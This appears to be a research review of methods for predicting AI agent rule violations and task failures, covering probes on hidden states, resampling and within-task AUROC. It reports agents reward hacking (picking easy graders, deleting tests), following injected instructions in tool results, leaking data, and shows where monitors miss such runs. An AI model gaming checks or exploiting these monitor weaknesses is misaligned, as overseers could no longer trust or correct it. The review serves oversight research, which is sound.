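A monitor of stated plans can catch a violation only if the agent states its plan beforehand, so its detection rate can't exceed the share of violating runs in which this happens. Its false-alarm rate depends on how often agents in harmless runs consider a forbidden action and then decide against it. A monitor that treats every mention of a rule as a warning would penalise the agents that reason most carefully about the rules.

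Some violations are unplanned. An agent might copy names into the summary because it did not notice them or did not know that the consultant worked outside the company. Its reasoning would then look the same as in a harmless run, so stated intentions can help only with deliberate violations.

The training data for PROACT-Agent cannot show how often agents announce a violation. Many of the original records contained no reasoning, so Jia and colleagues had a language model write a plausible explanation for each action. That model could see the action it was explaining, so it could supply a motive even where the agent expressed none. Jia and colleagues say that these explanations are not the agent's actual reasoning. A guard trained on them may rely on statements that real agents often leave out.

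*PrefixGuard* measures how well one kind of written statement predicts task failure, though not policy violations. In the TerminalBench runs, agents claimed to have finished before reaching the verification stage in 11.6% of failed runs and 2.1% of successful ones. About 92% of the runs with a premature claim failed, compared with about 67% of all the test runs. The claim is therefore a fairly reliable sign of failure, but a monitor that used only this sign would miss about 88% of failures.

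## Forecasts from the agent's internal states

An agent may break a rule without first writing down a plan to do so. But the model computes each action before producing it, and that computation may contain signs of a coming violation, which researchers look for with probes. Most of this research covers single answers to questions, and only a few studies have tested probes on agents that act over many steps.

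### How a probe learns to forecast

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and every layer outputs a hidden state of thousands of numbers. A simple probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

score = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the hidden state, *w* the list of weights, *b* a constant, and σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training changes only *w* and *b*, not the language model.

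A probe's training labels determine whether it detects or forecasts. To forecast the leak in the email run, researchers would collect many similar runs and record the hidden state at one layer, at the last token before the agent chooses what to do with its saved summary. They would label each hidden state by whether the agent later emailed personal data. If they instead labelled the states by whether the summary already contained names, the same method would produce a detector.

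Forecasting works only if hidden states contain information about tokens that the model has not yet produced. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much information a model's states before its output contain about its later states. In tasks that required a long plan, this information extended well past the next token, but in tasks where only local grammar mattered, it was concentrated near the next token. The models also kept information about correct continuations that they did not produce. An agent's hidden states can therefore contain information about a forbidden action that the agent will not take.

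In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) tested forecasts made before the first output token. They trained linear probes to predict what the model would eventually do from the hidden state of the last prompt token at layer 18 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. Each probe gave a forecast only when its confidence passed a threshold, which they set on separate examples so that at least 90% of forecasts were right.

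Some probes predicted whether the model would decline to answer. They gave a forecast for 83% of prompts in a collection of malicious and harmless requests, and for 44% and 15% of prompts in two collections of answerable and unanswerable questions. More than 90% of these forecasts were correct. Other probes predicted the answer the model would reach after writing out an explanation. Across 27 datasets, skipping the explanation whenever the probe's confidence was high reduced computation by 65% on average and lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points.

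The probes were close to chance at predicting whether the model's answer would be wrong. They also did slightly worse on prompts that led to longer outputs, which is a concern for agents, whose runs are far longer than any of these answers.

### Recognising the prompt or reading the run

Ashok and May instructed the model to refuse malicious requests, so a probe that detected malicious requests could forecast most of the refusals. A probe trained on the email task could similarly learn that customer records and an outside recipient usually end in a leak. It would give a high score even to an agent that was about to remove the names.

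A probe that reads only the last prompt token can at best predict which tasks are more likely to lead to a violation, not which runs of a task will. The hidden state at that token is the same in every run of a task, because the runs differ only in the tokens the model samples afterwards. The probe therefore gives every run the same score, and its within-task AUROC is exactly 0.5. A probe must read later tokens to distinguish between the runs.

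In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) used a probe to predict whether a model with 2.6 billion parameters would answer synthetic logic questions correctly. The model answered each question four times, and the probe read the hidden states over the first 48 tokens of each answer. Kirin excluded answers that had already stated a conclusion by that point. The probe achieved an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for a baseline that used the probabilities the model had given to its own tokens.

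The gap mostly disappeared once the baseline included simple facts about the question, such as its length and number of proof steps. On 1,164 new questions, this baseline scored 0.681 and the probe 0.683. Together they scored 0.734, but the interval for the improvement included zero. Much of what the probe predicted could therefore be predicted from the question alone.

Comparing a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question removes the effect of difficulty. The probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 such pairs, compared with 52% for the baseline, so its score reflected something about the individual run. That may have been how quickly the run reached an answer. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe scored the correct answer higher 76% of the time when the incorrect answer came sooner, but only 52% of the time otherwise. On school mathematics problems, it scored the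 correct answer higher in 53% of same-problem comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance.

A classifier that read only the text did about as well as the probe. Kirin fine-tuned DeBERTa, a small language model, on the same 48 tokens, and it chose the correct answer in 72% of the 73 pairs. On the first set of questions, its AUROC was 0.770, slightly above the probe's. But when Kirin labelled each response by its first answer instead of its last, DeBERTa's AUROC fell to 0.523, while the probe's was 0.777.

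In principle, hidden states cannot contain more information than the full text, because the model computes them from the text with fixed weights. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, states this as

I(*Y*; *A* | *O*) = 0,

where *O* is everything the model has read, *A* is its activations and *Y* is its later behaviour. Once *O* is known, *A* provides no further information about *Y*. A probe can still be worth using, because it may extract the information with less data or computation than a text classifier needs. It may also help if the monitor cannot see everything the model has read, for example when a provider hides the reasoning.

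### Following the score through the reasoning

Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, computed a probe's score after every token of a model's reasoning to predict whether the final reply would be harmful. They used seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

When the probe read only the current token, its score moved by 0.26 on average from one token to the next. With swings that large, a score would probably cross almost any alert threshold at some point in a long run. The researchers therefore had the probe keep the highest value so far of each number in a transformed version *z* of the hidden state:

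*z̄*ₜ = max over *i* ≤ *t* of *z*ᵢ

This made the score stable and improved the forecasts. At the end of the reasoning, the average AUROC was 0.925, compared with 0.720 for a probe that read only the last token.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues also trained probes without using any of the model's own replies. They put labelled examples from existing datasets into a template that asked the model whether the text was harmful. Averaged over the seven models, these probes had an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.96 for probes trained on the model's actual reasoning and replies. They conclude that the template examples are nearly sufficient for training. The result also implies that a probe can make most of its forecast by recognising harmful content, with little information about how the model tends to respond to it.

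Recognising content helps less when the reasoning looks safe but the reply turns out to be harmful. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the probes caught about 40% of these cases, though there were few to test.

Forecasts of harmful replies improved steadily as the reasoning went on, but forecasts of mathematical errors were almost as good after the first 5% of the reasoning as at the end. Chrabąszcz and colleagues suggest that faulty reasoning is erratic from the start, but a probe that mainly detected hard problems would show the same pattern.

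### Resampling from a prefix

Researchers check a probe's score for a prefix by resampling. They restore the agent to its state at that prefix, let the same model continue many times, and compare the score with the fraction of continuations that break the rule. A single run is not enough to check a score of 0.12, because the run either ends in a violation or does not.

Suppose researchers continue the email run 100 times from the point where the agent has saved the summary, and 12 continuations send personal data to the consultant. The estimated probability of a violation is 12%. Its standard error is √(0.12 × 0.88 / 100), or about 3.2 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 6% to 18%. Halving the width of the interval would take 400 continuations. If the true probability is 12%, researchers who ran only eight continuations would have a 36% chance of seeing no violation,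 since 0.88⁸ = 0.36.

Resampling takes too much computation for most live monitoring. In a 20-step run, one continuation from the start takes 20 steps, one from after the first step takes 19, and so on down to one, for a total of 210 steps. Running 100 continuations from every prefix would therefore take 21,000 steps. Each continuation also needs its own copy of the files and the mail server, and a stand-in for anyone who might reply. If the stand-ins behave differently from real customers, the estimate will be wrong however many continuations are run.

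The 100 continuations in the example share one prefix, so the best score any monitor can give at that point is 0.12. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that a function of the prefix can exactly recover a quantity that depends on later steps only if that quantity is the same in every continuation of the prefix. Better training or a larger probe cannot remove this limit.

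A language model can also predict what a proposed action would lead to. This uses far fewer tokens than resampling, but it relies on one model's prediction instead of a count of outcomes. Zhao and colleagues tested guards that made these predictions before the agent could act. The guarded agents used about 6.3 times as many tokens as unguarded ones on digital office tasks and 3.2 times as many on household tasks. Most actions in the recorded runs were harmless, so some predictors had high overall accuracy even though they missed many risky actions.

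### Training on resampled runs

Developers can also do the resampling once, during training, and use the results to train a predictor that needs less compute. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026) ran a reasoning model ten times on each prompt. For each run, they calculated the share of the other runs that reached the same answer. They then trained a copy of the model, called a Behavior Forecaster, to predict this share from that run alone.

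The forecasts were scored by rank correlation, which is 1 if they put all runs in the right order and 0 if their order is unrelated to the right one. For runs of Qwen3.5-2B, the forecaster scored 0.74. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were much larger but had no training on this model's runs, scored 0.22 and 0.27 from the same text. The forecaster used less than a ten-thousandth of their estimated computation.

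Tests on another model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, show where the information came from.

| Version of the forecaster | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Full training on prompt, reasoning and answer | 0.568 |
| Same, but starting from random weights | 0.477 |
| Original model unchanged, only the output network trained | 0.475 |
| Full training on the prompt alone | 0.348 |
| Full training on prompt and answer, without reasoning | 0.316 |

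The prompt alone gave more than half of the full correlation, probably because some questions produce more consistent answers than others. Adding the reasoning helped considerably. The version that left the original model unchanged, which is the closest to an ordinary probe, did no better than a network trained on the text from random weights. The hidden states contained useful information, but an ordinary probe did not extract all of it.

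The forecaster also needed training on the type of task it was forecasting. On datasets it had not been trained on, the correlations were 0.24, 0.12 and almost zero. Up to about 600 further training steps on each new dataset raised them to 0.54, 0.19 and 0.44.

The forecaster reads a finished run, including the answer, and predicts how consistent the model would be if it started again. A version for policy violations would have to learn from prefixes of agent runs, each labelled with the share of its continuations that break the rule. Levy and colleagues did not test agents, and producing these labels would take far more resources because every continuation would need a working environment.

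### Distance in activation space

Perhaps the most literal way to measure distance from a failure is to compare hidden states directly. If successful runs stay in one region of activation space, a run that is going wrong might drift away from it. Subhnil and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models.

They first had to establish when each attempt went wrong. They split the model's reasoning into steps and resampled 4 to 16 continuations from many of the prefixes. Let V(*t*) be the share of continuations from step *t* that reach the correct answer. The best value still to come is

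V*(*t*) = max over *t*′ ≥ *t* of V(*t*′),

and the failing step is the first at which V* is 0.1 or less. From there on, the model almost never recovers. *PIVOT* located the last recoverable point of a travel-planning agent in a similar way.

For each step in 76 failed attempts by the smaller model, they then measured how far the step's hidden state was from the hidden states in correct attempts at the same problem, using four different distance measures. The AUROC for picking out the failing step was close to 0.5 at every layer they tested. At the layers they used for their other probes, the distance did worse than assuming that later steps were more likely to be the failing one. A plain distance includes every difference between two hidden states, even differences in wording, so it may obscure a small change that matters for the outcome.

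Trained probes did little better. One type of probe predicted the failing step from the hidden states of the whole completed attempt. On 2,289 failed attempts by the smaller model, none of ten training runs produced a probe that beat a rule that always guesses the same fraction of the way through. Averaging the predictions of five such probes did beat the rule under one of two training settings, so the hidden states probably contain some information about the failing step. Another probe was trained to predict the resampled success rates, but its average error was larger than that of always predicting zero.

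These results may reflect noise in the labels as much as the hidden states, because 4 to 16 continuations give only a rough success rate. Subhnil and colleagues think this noise is the main limitation. They also did not measure how much the outcome varies among continuations of the same prefix, so they cannot say whether their theorem explains the probes' failure.

A separate probe predicted only whether the final answer was correct. It had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.77 to 0.78 for a classifier using eleven simple text features. For the larger model, it missed 81% of the attempts that one step had made unrecoverable and 47% of those that had stayed recoverable. If the same holds for agents, a probe trained on general signs of success could miss runs that a single action ruins, and many policy violations are of this kind.

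### Probes on agents that act over many steps

Except for those on Zhao and colleagues' guards, the experiments described so far concern single answers. An agent also reads tool results that can change what it does next, and it can break some rules only when the opportunity arises in its environment. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) reports that linear probes identified unsafe agent trajectories on six benchmarks more reliably than the outputs of guard models did, but this result concerns detection rather than forecasting.

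Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent MechSuits*, tested whether a probe could flag a harmful command one step ahead. They ran command-line agents on 98 malicious and 96 harmless tasks, and trained a probe to recognise harmful steps from the hidden state just before each action. When they applied it to the step before each harmful one, it flagged 92.3% of these steps for one model and 96.8% for another.

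The published percentages are all multiples of 1/13 for the first model and 1/31 for the second, so the tests probably contained only 13 and 31 steps. All of these steps came before a harmful action, so the tests can't measure the false-alarm rate. Language models that classified the same steps from the text flagged between 8% and 87% of them, but this range may only reflect how readily each model flags steps in general.

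All the harmful steps came from malicious tasks, so the probe may have been detecting malicious tasks. Its harmless training examples included refusals in malicious tasks, but no ordinary preparatory steps from those tasks. A probe could therefore learn to flag every step in which the agent complied with a malicious request. The probe did not trigger reliably in a further test, where the user's task was harmless and the malicious instruction was hidden in a tool result. Luo and colleagues call their evidence for forecasting preliminary.

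*From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) studies reward hacking, in which an agent earns a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. Wilhelm and Kao added actions such as "choose easy grader" to a simulated household game and fine-tuned versions of a Qwen model on different proportions of reward-hacking examples. While each model reasoned, a classifier scored its activations for signs of reward hacking, and the researchers used these scores to predict the model's next action.

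The AUROC was 0.769 for exploits and 0.565 for a broader category of bad actions, which included invalid and counterproductive moves. Flagging the riskiest fifth of steps would have caught 68% of exploits. But only about 2.5% of steps preceded an exploit, so these figures imply that about one flag in twelve would have been correct. The results seem to combine the differently trained versions of the model. If so, part of the AUROC may come from recognising which version was running.

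A version trained on a mixture of harmless and reward-hacking examples exploited the grading more often than the version with the highest average activation. Wilhelm and Kao conclude that a high score indicates a tendency that leads to an exploit only in some situations. Adding details of the situation and the model's uncertainty about its next token raised the AUROC for bad actions to 0.667 but did not improve it for exploits.

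*Breaking Bad* (2026) looks for an earlier precursor. The researchers built a measure of whether the model's hidden states indicate that things are "going badly". They used no examples of reward hacking, so the measure is less likely to depend on recognising familiar exploits. They report that the "going badly" state precedes reward hacking and, based on experiments that altered it directly, helps to cause it. The measure would presumably also respond to agents that are struggling with a task but will not cheat, so its false-alarm rate could be high.

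Gao's main agent test used the AgentDojo attacks. A probe read the agent's activations just after a tool result with a hidden instruction arrived and predicted whether the agent would follow the instruction. The agent made ten attempts at each case, and the AUROC over all attempts was 0.92. Gao set a threshold intended to cause false alarms in no more than 5% of cases. At that threshold, the probe detected none of the 38 cases in which at least one attempt was unsafe. At a threshold intended to limit false alarms to 10%, the actual rate was 18.7%.

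The 5% threshold was strict because an alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm for the whole case. But the AUROC did not show the problem. In a test on single answers, a monitor that combined activations with visible features forecast refusals with a similar AUROC of 0.935 and detected 72% of them at its own 5% threshold.

The AgentDojo figure also combines attempts at different attacks, so the probe may only have detected which hidden instructions usually succeed. Predicting which of ten attempts at the same attack will succeed is harder, and probes have done little better than chance on repeated runs of the same coding task.

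## Repeated runs of the same task: does the signal come from the run?

To test whether a monitor's signal comes from the run or only from the task, researchers can have one agent attempt the same task many times and compare only those attempts. The instructions, tools and model are the same each time, so any difference between good and bad attempts must have arisen during the run. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues made this comparison with about 164,000 recorded runs. They studied task failure, but the same method would work for policy violations.

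### What a pooled AUROC measures

In the earlier example, an agent failed an easy programming task once in ten attempts and a hard one nine times in ten. A predictor that knew only these failure rates had an AUROC of 0.90 when the runs of both tasks were pooled and compared together.

The ten failures and ten successes form 100 pairs of one failure and one success. In 18 of them (1 × 9 + 9 × 1), both runs come from the same task and have the same score, so each pair counts as half. Another 81 pairs combine a failure on the hard task with a success on the easy one, and the predictor ranks them correctly. The last pair combines the one failure on the easy task with the one success on the hard task, and the predictor ranks them incorrectly. The total is (18 × 0.5 + 81)/100 = 0.90.

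In general,

A(pooled) = *w* · A(within) + (1 − *w*) · A(cross),

where *w* is the share of pairs in which the same model attempted the same task, A(within) is the AUROC over those pairs, and A(cross) is the AUROC over all the others. In the example, *w* is 0.18, A(within) is 0.5 and A(cross) is 81/82.

The share *w* shrinks quickly as a benchmark grows, because each failure is compared with many more successes on other tasks. It was 0.068% in a collection with 500 tasks and ten runs of each, and 0.0034% in one with 6,306 tasks. If a monitor improved from chance to perfect accuracy on same-task pairs in the first collection, and its other comparisons stayed the same, its pooled AUROC would rise by only 0.0003.

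Within-task AUROC leaves out the other comparisons. If a model fails *f* times and succeeds *s* times on a task, there are *f* · *s* pairs to compare, and

A(within) = Σ (*f* · *s* · A) / Σ (*f* · *s*),

where A is the AUROC for that model on that task and the sums run over all combinations of model and task. Five failures and five successes give 25 pairs, while one failure and nine successes give only nine. A task on which every attempt ends the same way gives none, so the measure covers only tasks on which the agent's results vary.

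### How far task difficulty alone can go

The runs came from four public collections.

| Collection | Kind of work | Runs | Tasks | Models | Model–task combinations with both outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | Coding | 80,036 | 3,591 | 3 | 926 |
| SWE-rebench | Coding | 67,074 | 6,306 | 1 | 1,741 |
| LiveClawBench | Assistant work in ten domains | 6,834 | 134 | 17 | 500 |
| Latent Programming Horizons | Coding | 10,000 | 500 | 2 | 377 |

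Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues first measured how well a predictor could do without using data from the run itself. Their difficulty oracle scores each run by the failure rate of the same model's other attempts at the same task. Its pooled AUROC was 0.945 on SWE-agent and 0.974 on SWE-rebench, while published AUROCs for failure predictors that use data from the run range from 0.85 to 0.94. Within a task, the oracle's AUROC is 0.5, because it has no information about the individual attempt.

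The oracle requires a record of earlier attempts, but cruder information is also predictive. On LiveClawBench, the difficulty level and subject area that the benchmark's makers assigned to each task gave a pooled AUROC of 0.826, 0.134 higher than a predictor that read the trajectory. Earlier attempts at the same task gave 0.894, and adding the complete trajectory of the current run raised this only to 0.923. The text of the coding tasks was less informative, with an AUROC of about 0.6.

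Rates of rule-breaking can differ just as much between tasks. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), 17 models each attempted 38 research tasks once, and every model exploited the evaluation on at least three of them instead of solving the task as intended. The models did so in 30.5% of attempts at one type of task and 2.9% at the other. At these rates, a predictor using only the type of task would have an AUROC of about 0.75. Task category alone was enough to match the published results for Dhodapkar and Pishori's Markov monitor.

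### What the run itself reveals

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then trained predictors on the first turns of each run, using features such as message lengths, error messages, repetition and the variety of tools. They trained and tested on different tasks, whereas PrefixGuard's evaluation used the same tasks for both. The table gives the results for SWE-agent.

| Turns read | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
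|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| 5 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| 10 | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| 20 | 0.746 | 0.653 |

After five turns, the predictor could tell moderately well which tasks were likely to fail, but it could barely distinguish failed from successful attempts at the same task. On SWE-rebench, the within-task figure stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 from two turns to twenty, while the pooled figure was about 0.67. On LiveClawBench, the within-task figure was between 0.50 and 0.54.

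SWE-agent runs that last at least ten turns become more predictable as they go on. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested these 63,657 runs separately because short runs drop out of the later rows, which could by itself have made the earlier figures rise. Within-task AUROC still rose, from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. Training a predictor specifically to rank attempts at the same task helped only slightly, giving 0.547 after five turns.

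#### Look-ahead leakage

Many studies test a monitor after a fixed fraction of the run, such as the first quarter. A live monitor can't do this, because nobody knows in advance how long the run will be. Using a fraction also causes look-ahead leakage, because it reveals how long the run will be. If the first quarter is ten turns, the run will last 40, and long runs may fail more often than short ones.

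Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured the effect of this leak of the run's final length by rebuilding the predictor in *Automata from Agent Traces*. Its AUROC was 0.630 when it used the first quarter of each run, and 0.566 when it used a fixed number of turns that covered about as much of the run. The run's final length alone gave 0.614, so most of the advantage probably came from the leak. The averages reported for TRACES, taken after 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of each run, could be too high for the same reason.

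#### Published monitors and hidden states

Better methods might find a signal that simple features miss, so the study also tested monitors designed by other groups. The rebuilt Automata predictor matched its published pooled result on complete runs (0.806, compared with 0.799). After one turn, its within-task AUROC was 0.507.

EarlyEval, a released system for ending evaluation runs early, had a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 on SWE-rebench before the agent had acted, so all of that signal came from the task. Its within-task AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.52 over the first five steps and was still below 0.58 at the end of the run. A third monitor, by Dubey, reached 0.55 to 0.57, and only late in the run.

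Latent Programming Horizons replayed runs from two open models, whose hidden states it could read, and trained linear probes at four layers after one, three, five and ten turns. The average within-task AUROC was close to chance, at 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other. The probes did work in other tests. They found the outcome perfectly when it was planted in the input, and they identified which software project the agent was working on almost without error.

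For one of the two models, the test ruled out a within-task AUROC above roughly 0.55 but could have missed a weak signal of 0.53. The researchers also had to leave out that model's runs of more than 16,000 tokens to save memory, and a signal would have had the most time to develop in those runs.

#### Stronger agents are harder to predict

Across the 17 models on LiveClawBench, within-task AUROC tended to be lower for more capable models (a correlation of −0.66). It was 0.83 for the weakest model and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. These per-model figures are rough because the whole collection has only 1,000 same-task pairs, about 59 per model. But the SWE-agent runs, which have far more pairs, show the same pattern. After ten turns, within-task AUROC was 0.636 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model and 0.569 for the 405-billion-parameter one.

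The models differ in more than capability, so Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues treat this as an association. It may be because weak agents fail visibly, repeating commands and collecting error messages, while strong agents fail through a single plausible mistake. The agents companies now use are much stronger than any Llama-3 model, so the lower figures probably apply better to them.

### The accuracy that early stopping needs

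A weak signal could still be useful if acting on it had little downside. To test this, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues simulated an operator trying to solve as many different tasks as possible with a fixed budget of tokens. At each turn, the operator picks a task, draws one of that task's recorded runs at random and subtracts the tokens the run used from the budget. Stopping a run early saves the tokens it would still have used, but forfeits the task if the run would have succeeded.

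Knowing how difficult the tasks were helped a great deal. With two million tokens, an operator who tried every task in turn solved 53. One who used another model's results to choose promising tasks solved 162, close to the 173 possible with perfect knowledge of the success rates.

The monitor's alerts did not help. An operator who chose promising tasks and also used the rebuilt Automata predictor, which could stop a run after five turns, solved on average 0.6 to 4.2 fewer tasks than one who only chose promising tasks, depending on the budget. This difference was too small to distinguish from zero. An operator who used only the monitor did no better than one who tried every task in turn.

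The researchers then replaced the real monitor with artificial ones whose within-task AUROC they could set. Stopping runs after five turns began to help at an AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of ten million tokens, and at about 0.93 with five million. If the monitor made more of its mistakes on hard tasks, the AUROC had to be at least 0.90. Real monitors reached 0.50 to 0.55 after five turns. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor did not help with budgets of two to ten million tokens, but it did with 25 million.

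These thresholds do not apply to policy violations. A correct stop in the simulation saves some tokens, while one in the email run would keep customers' data inside the company, which could justify many more wrong stops. The simulation also replayed old runs, so it leaves out anything a live agent might do after an interruption.

*Divergent Paths* (2026), another study of task failure, describes a predictor that can stop a run early as a likely success or failure, or let it continue. On tasks kept out of training, it stopped 45% of customer-service runs with 84% accuracy, and 37% of runs on a test of tool use with 90% accuracy. It was close to chance on a set of simulated medical consultations. Testing on new tasks does not remove the effect of difficulty, because a predictor can learn what a hard task looks like and recognise a new one. Removing that effect requires comparing attempts at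 the same task.

### Runs with an inserted violation

Another way to control for the task is to build runs in pairs. For *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) collected 127 patterns of misconduct by coding agents from incidents they had seen in practice, security databases and reports of AI failures. For each pair, a language model wrote two runs of the same task, which no agent carried out. The agent does the work faithfully in the clean run, but in the rogue run it begins a violation at a marked step, for example by sending passwords to an outside server.

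The paper scores monitors on timing. If the violation begins at step *r* and the first alert comes at step *d*, the intervention gap is the average of *d* − *r* over the rogue runs that the monitor flagged. This is lead time with the sign reversed. The early intervention rate is the share of those runs in which

*r* ≤ *d* ≤ *r* + 3.

A third measure, tokens saved, is the share of the text from the marked step onward that the agent had not yet acted on when the alert came. If a violation begins at step 6, alerts at steps 6 to 9 count as early and an alert at step 10 counts as late. Felicia and colleagues treat every alert before the marked step as a false alarm, so an alert at step 4 gets no credit.

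They tested four monitors on 108 pairs built from incident patterns that they had not used in development.

| Monitor | Rogue runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Early intervention rate | Average gap in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 847 text-matching rules | 86.1% | 77.8% | 0.23 | −5.0 |
| Limits on 23 kinds of behaviour | 24.1% | 25.0% | 0.08 | −5.3 |
| A language model (GPT-4.1-mini) | 95.4% | 5.6% | 0.89 | −0.4 |
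| Rules first, language model if unsure | 75.9% | 44.4% | 0.40 | −2.7 |

The 847 rules flagged 86% of the rogue runs, but their timing was no better than chance. An alert at a randomly chosen step would have had an early intervention rate of 0.24. The rules match patterns such as risky commands, which also occur in ordinary code, so they usually raised an alert long before anything had gone wrong.

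The language models did much better because they could judge what a command was for. OpenAI's o4-mini flagged only 0.9% of clean runs but missed 12% of the rogue ones. Both models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better.

The false-alarm rates in the table changed sharply on a larger set of 639 pairs. GPT-4.1-mini flagged 36.4% of clean runs instead of 5.6%, and it caught only about 62% of the rogue ones. The rules improved, flagging 18.6% of clean runs instead of 77.8%. Felicia and colleagues explain that the larger set came from the same templates they had used to develop the rules, which made its clean runs unusually easy for the rules and unusually hard for the language model. This makes sense of the rules' improvement, but it is less clear why the shared templates would make a language model raise false alarms six times as often.

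#### Why StepShield cannot test forecasting

GPT-4.1-mini's typical alert came at the marked step, when the agent had proposed the action but not yet carried it out. An alert at that point can block the action, but the scoring doesn't reward earlier alerts. Suppose StepShield included the email run and its annotators marked the step where the agent sends the email. A monitor that raised an alert when the agent saved customers' names in the summary would get no credit, even though operators want that kind of warning. If the annotators had instead marked the step where the agent saved the summary, the same alert would have counted as perfectly timed.

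A fairer test is to use the paired runs to check whether early alerts are more common in rogue runs than in clean ones. The published percentages allow a rough comparison. GPT-4.1-mini raised an alert before the marked step in about seven of the 108 rogue runs, and at some point in about six of the 108 clean runs. So there is little sign that it detected anything suspicious in advance.

The steps before the violation may contain no warning signs, because the researchers drew the marked step at random and then instructed the language model to begin the violation there. Nothing in the earlier steps leads to the violation, whereas a real agent might break a rule because it had run out of permitted options or misread a file. But the model had this instruction from the first line, so it may have left hints that a real agent would not. The steps before the mark also differ between the two runs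 of a pair. A monitor that did forecast these violations might therefore be responding to how the runs were written.

### Repeated runs in which agents break rules

*The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) comes closest to a test on real policy violations. It uses 24 task templates, each with two versions that differ in a single fact. In one template, the agent has to bring a company's cloud bill below $5,000 a month, and it could do so by stopping one group of servers. In one version, the agent then finds a note saying that another team has reserved the servers and that stopping them is not allowed, while in the other version stopping them is allowed. Four open models produced more than 200,000 runs, and the simulated environment recorded each violation automatically.

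Fayyazi and colleagues calculated AUROC only among runs of the same template by the same model. They compared a probe of the agent's hidden states with a classifier trained on the text so far and with a language model that read the agent's reasoning.

| What the monitor had to distinguish | Probe | Text classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the decisive fact: runs that later broke the rule from those that did not | 0.580 | 0.546 | 0.551 |
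| Just before the action: violations from all other actions | 0.941 | 0.934 | 0.944 |
| Just before the action: violations from the same action when allowed | 0.916 | 0.945 | 0.949 |

Before the decisive fact appears, the two versions of a task are identical, so no monitor can tell which one the agent is in, and AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.51, as expected. Once the agent had read the fact, the probe forecast violations slightly better than chance and slightly better than the text monitors. Two actions before the violation, the text classifier scored 0.05 higher than the probe. All three monitors were accurate once the agent had finished reasoning and was about to act, but an alert at that point can only block the action.

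As in the coding runs, the signal is weak early and strong late. This result is firmer evidence about rule-breaking than any pooled AUROC. However, two runs of the same template are not quite runs of the same task, because the companies, people and other details vary. Some of the small early signal could come from details that make a violation more likely. The tools were also simulated and never enforced the rules.

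Monitors can score well on within-task comparisons, so low figures do not mean that the measure is too strict. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a small model attempt each of several hundred programming problems many times, with prompts that encouraged cheating, such as deleting a test that the program fails. Among finished attempts at the same problem, their best monitor separated cheating from honest work with an AUROC of 0.998. A monitor that read only hidden states reached 0.949 when three quarters of the final turn was written. In the runs where the agent could not edit the tests, it reached 0.716 when one quarter was written.

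These figures mostly measure detection, because the model may already have written the cheating. Jiang and colleagues say they chose the cut-off points using the length of the finished turn and did not measure whether an alert came before the cheating began. Without the encouraging prompts, the model cheated in only 0.9% of attempts.

A simple count can also help distinguish runs with reward hacking from runs without it. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which compares runs by the same model on the same kind of task, the number of experiments the agent marked "keep" in its log separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.759. But the count covers the whole run, so it may be a by-product of the reward hacking and no use as a warning.

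Whether an agent writes down a rule that stands in its way is a poor predictor of whether it will break that rule. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) placed agents in simulated workplaces where they could finish the task only by breaking a rule. In a sample of 98 runs that broke a rule from an internal document, the agent had written the rule down beforehand in 87. But 88% of the sampled runs in which the agent stopped short also cited the rule or a missing approval. An alert on any mention of the rule would therefore have stopped most of the agents that were about to obey it. Each model attempted each version of a task only once under each condition, so the 13,968 runs can't be used to compare repeated attempts at the same task.

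### What a decisive study would look like

A decisive study would run one agent on the same tasks many times, resetting the files and accounts before each attempt. Code would check whether the agent broke the rule, and at which step. The researchers would train the monitor on other tasks and test it after a fixed number of steps, leaving out every run in which the agent had already broken the rule. They would report within-task AUROC by the number of steps left before the violation, comparing each violating run with harmless runs at the same step. Without that matching, the monitor could score well just by flagging long runs.

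The main obstacle is that violations can be rare. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), coding agents broke a rule about data or predictions in 10 of 312 runs. The worst combination in the study did so in 5 of 52. If a monitor guesses, its AUROC on *n* runs of one task with *v* violations varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

√( (*n* + 1) / (12 · *v* · (*n* − *v*)) ).

With 5 violations in 52 runs, the standard error of a chance-level AUROC is 0.14. A monitor would have to score about 0.77 or higher for us to be confident that it does better than chance.

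More tasks reduce the uncertainty. The table applies the same formula to a study with 20 tasks and 100 runs per task. It shows the lowest within-task AUROC that the study would have an 80% chance of distinguishing from guessing.

| Share of runs with a violation | Lowest detectable within-task AUROC |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.54 |
| 10% | 0.56 |
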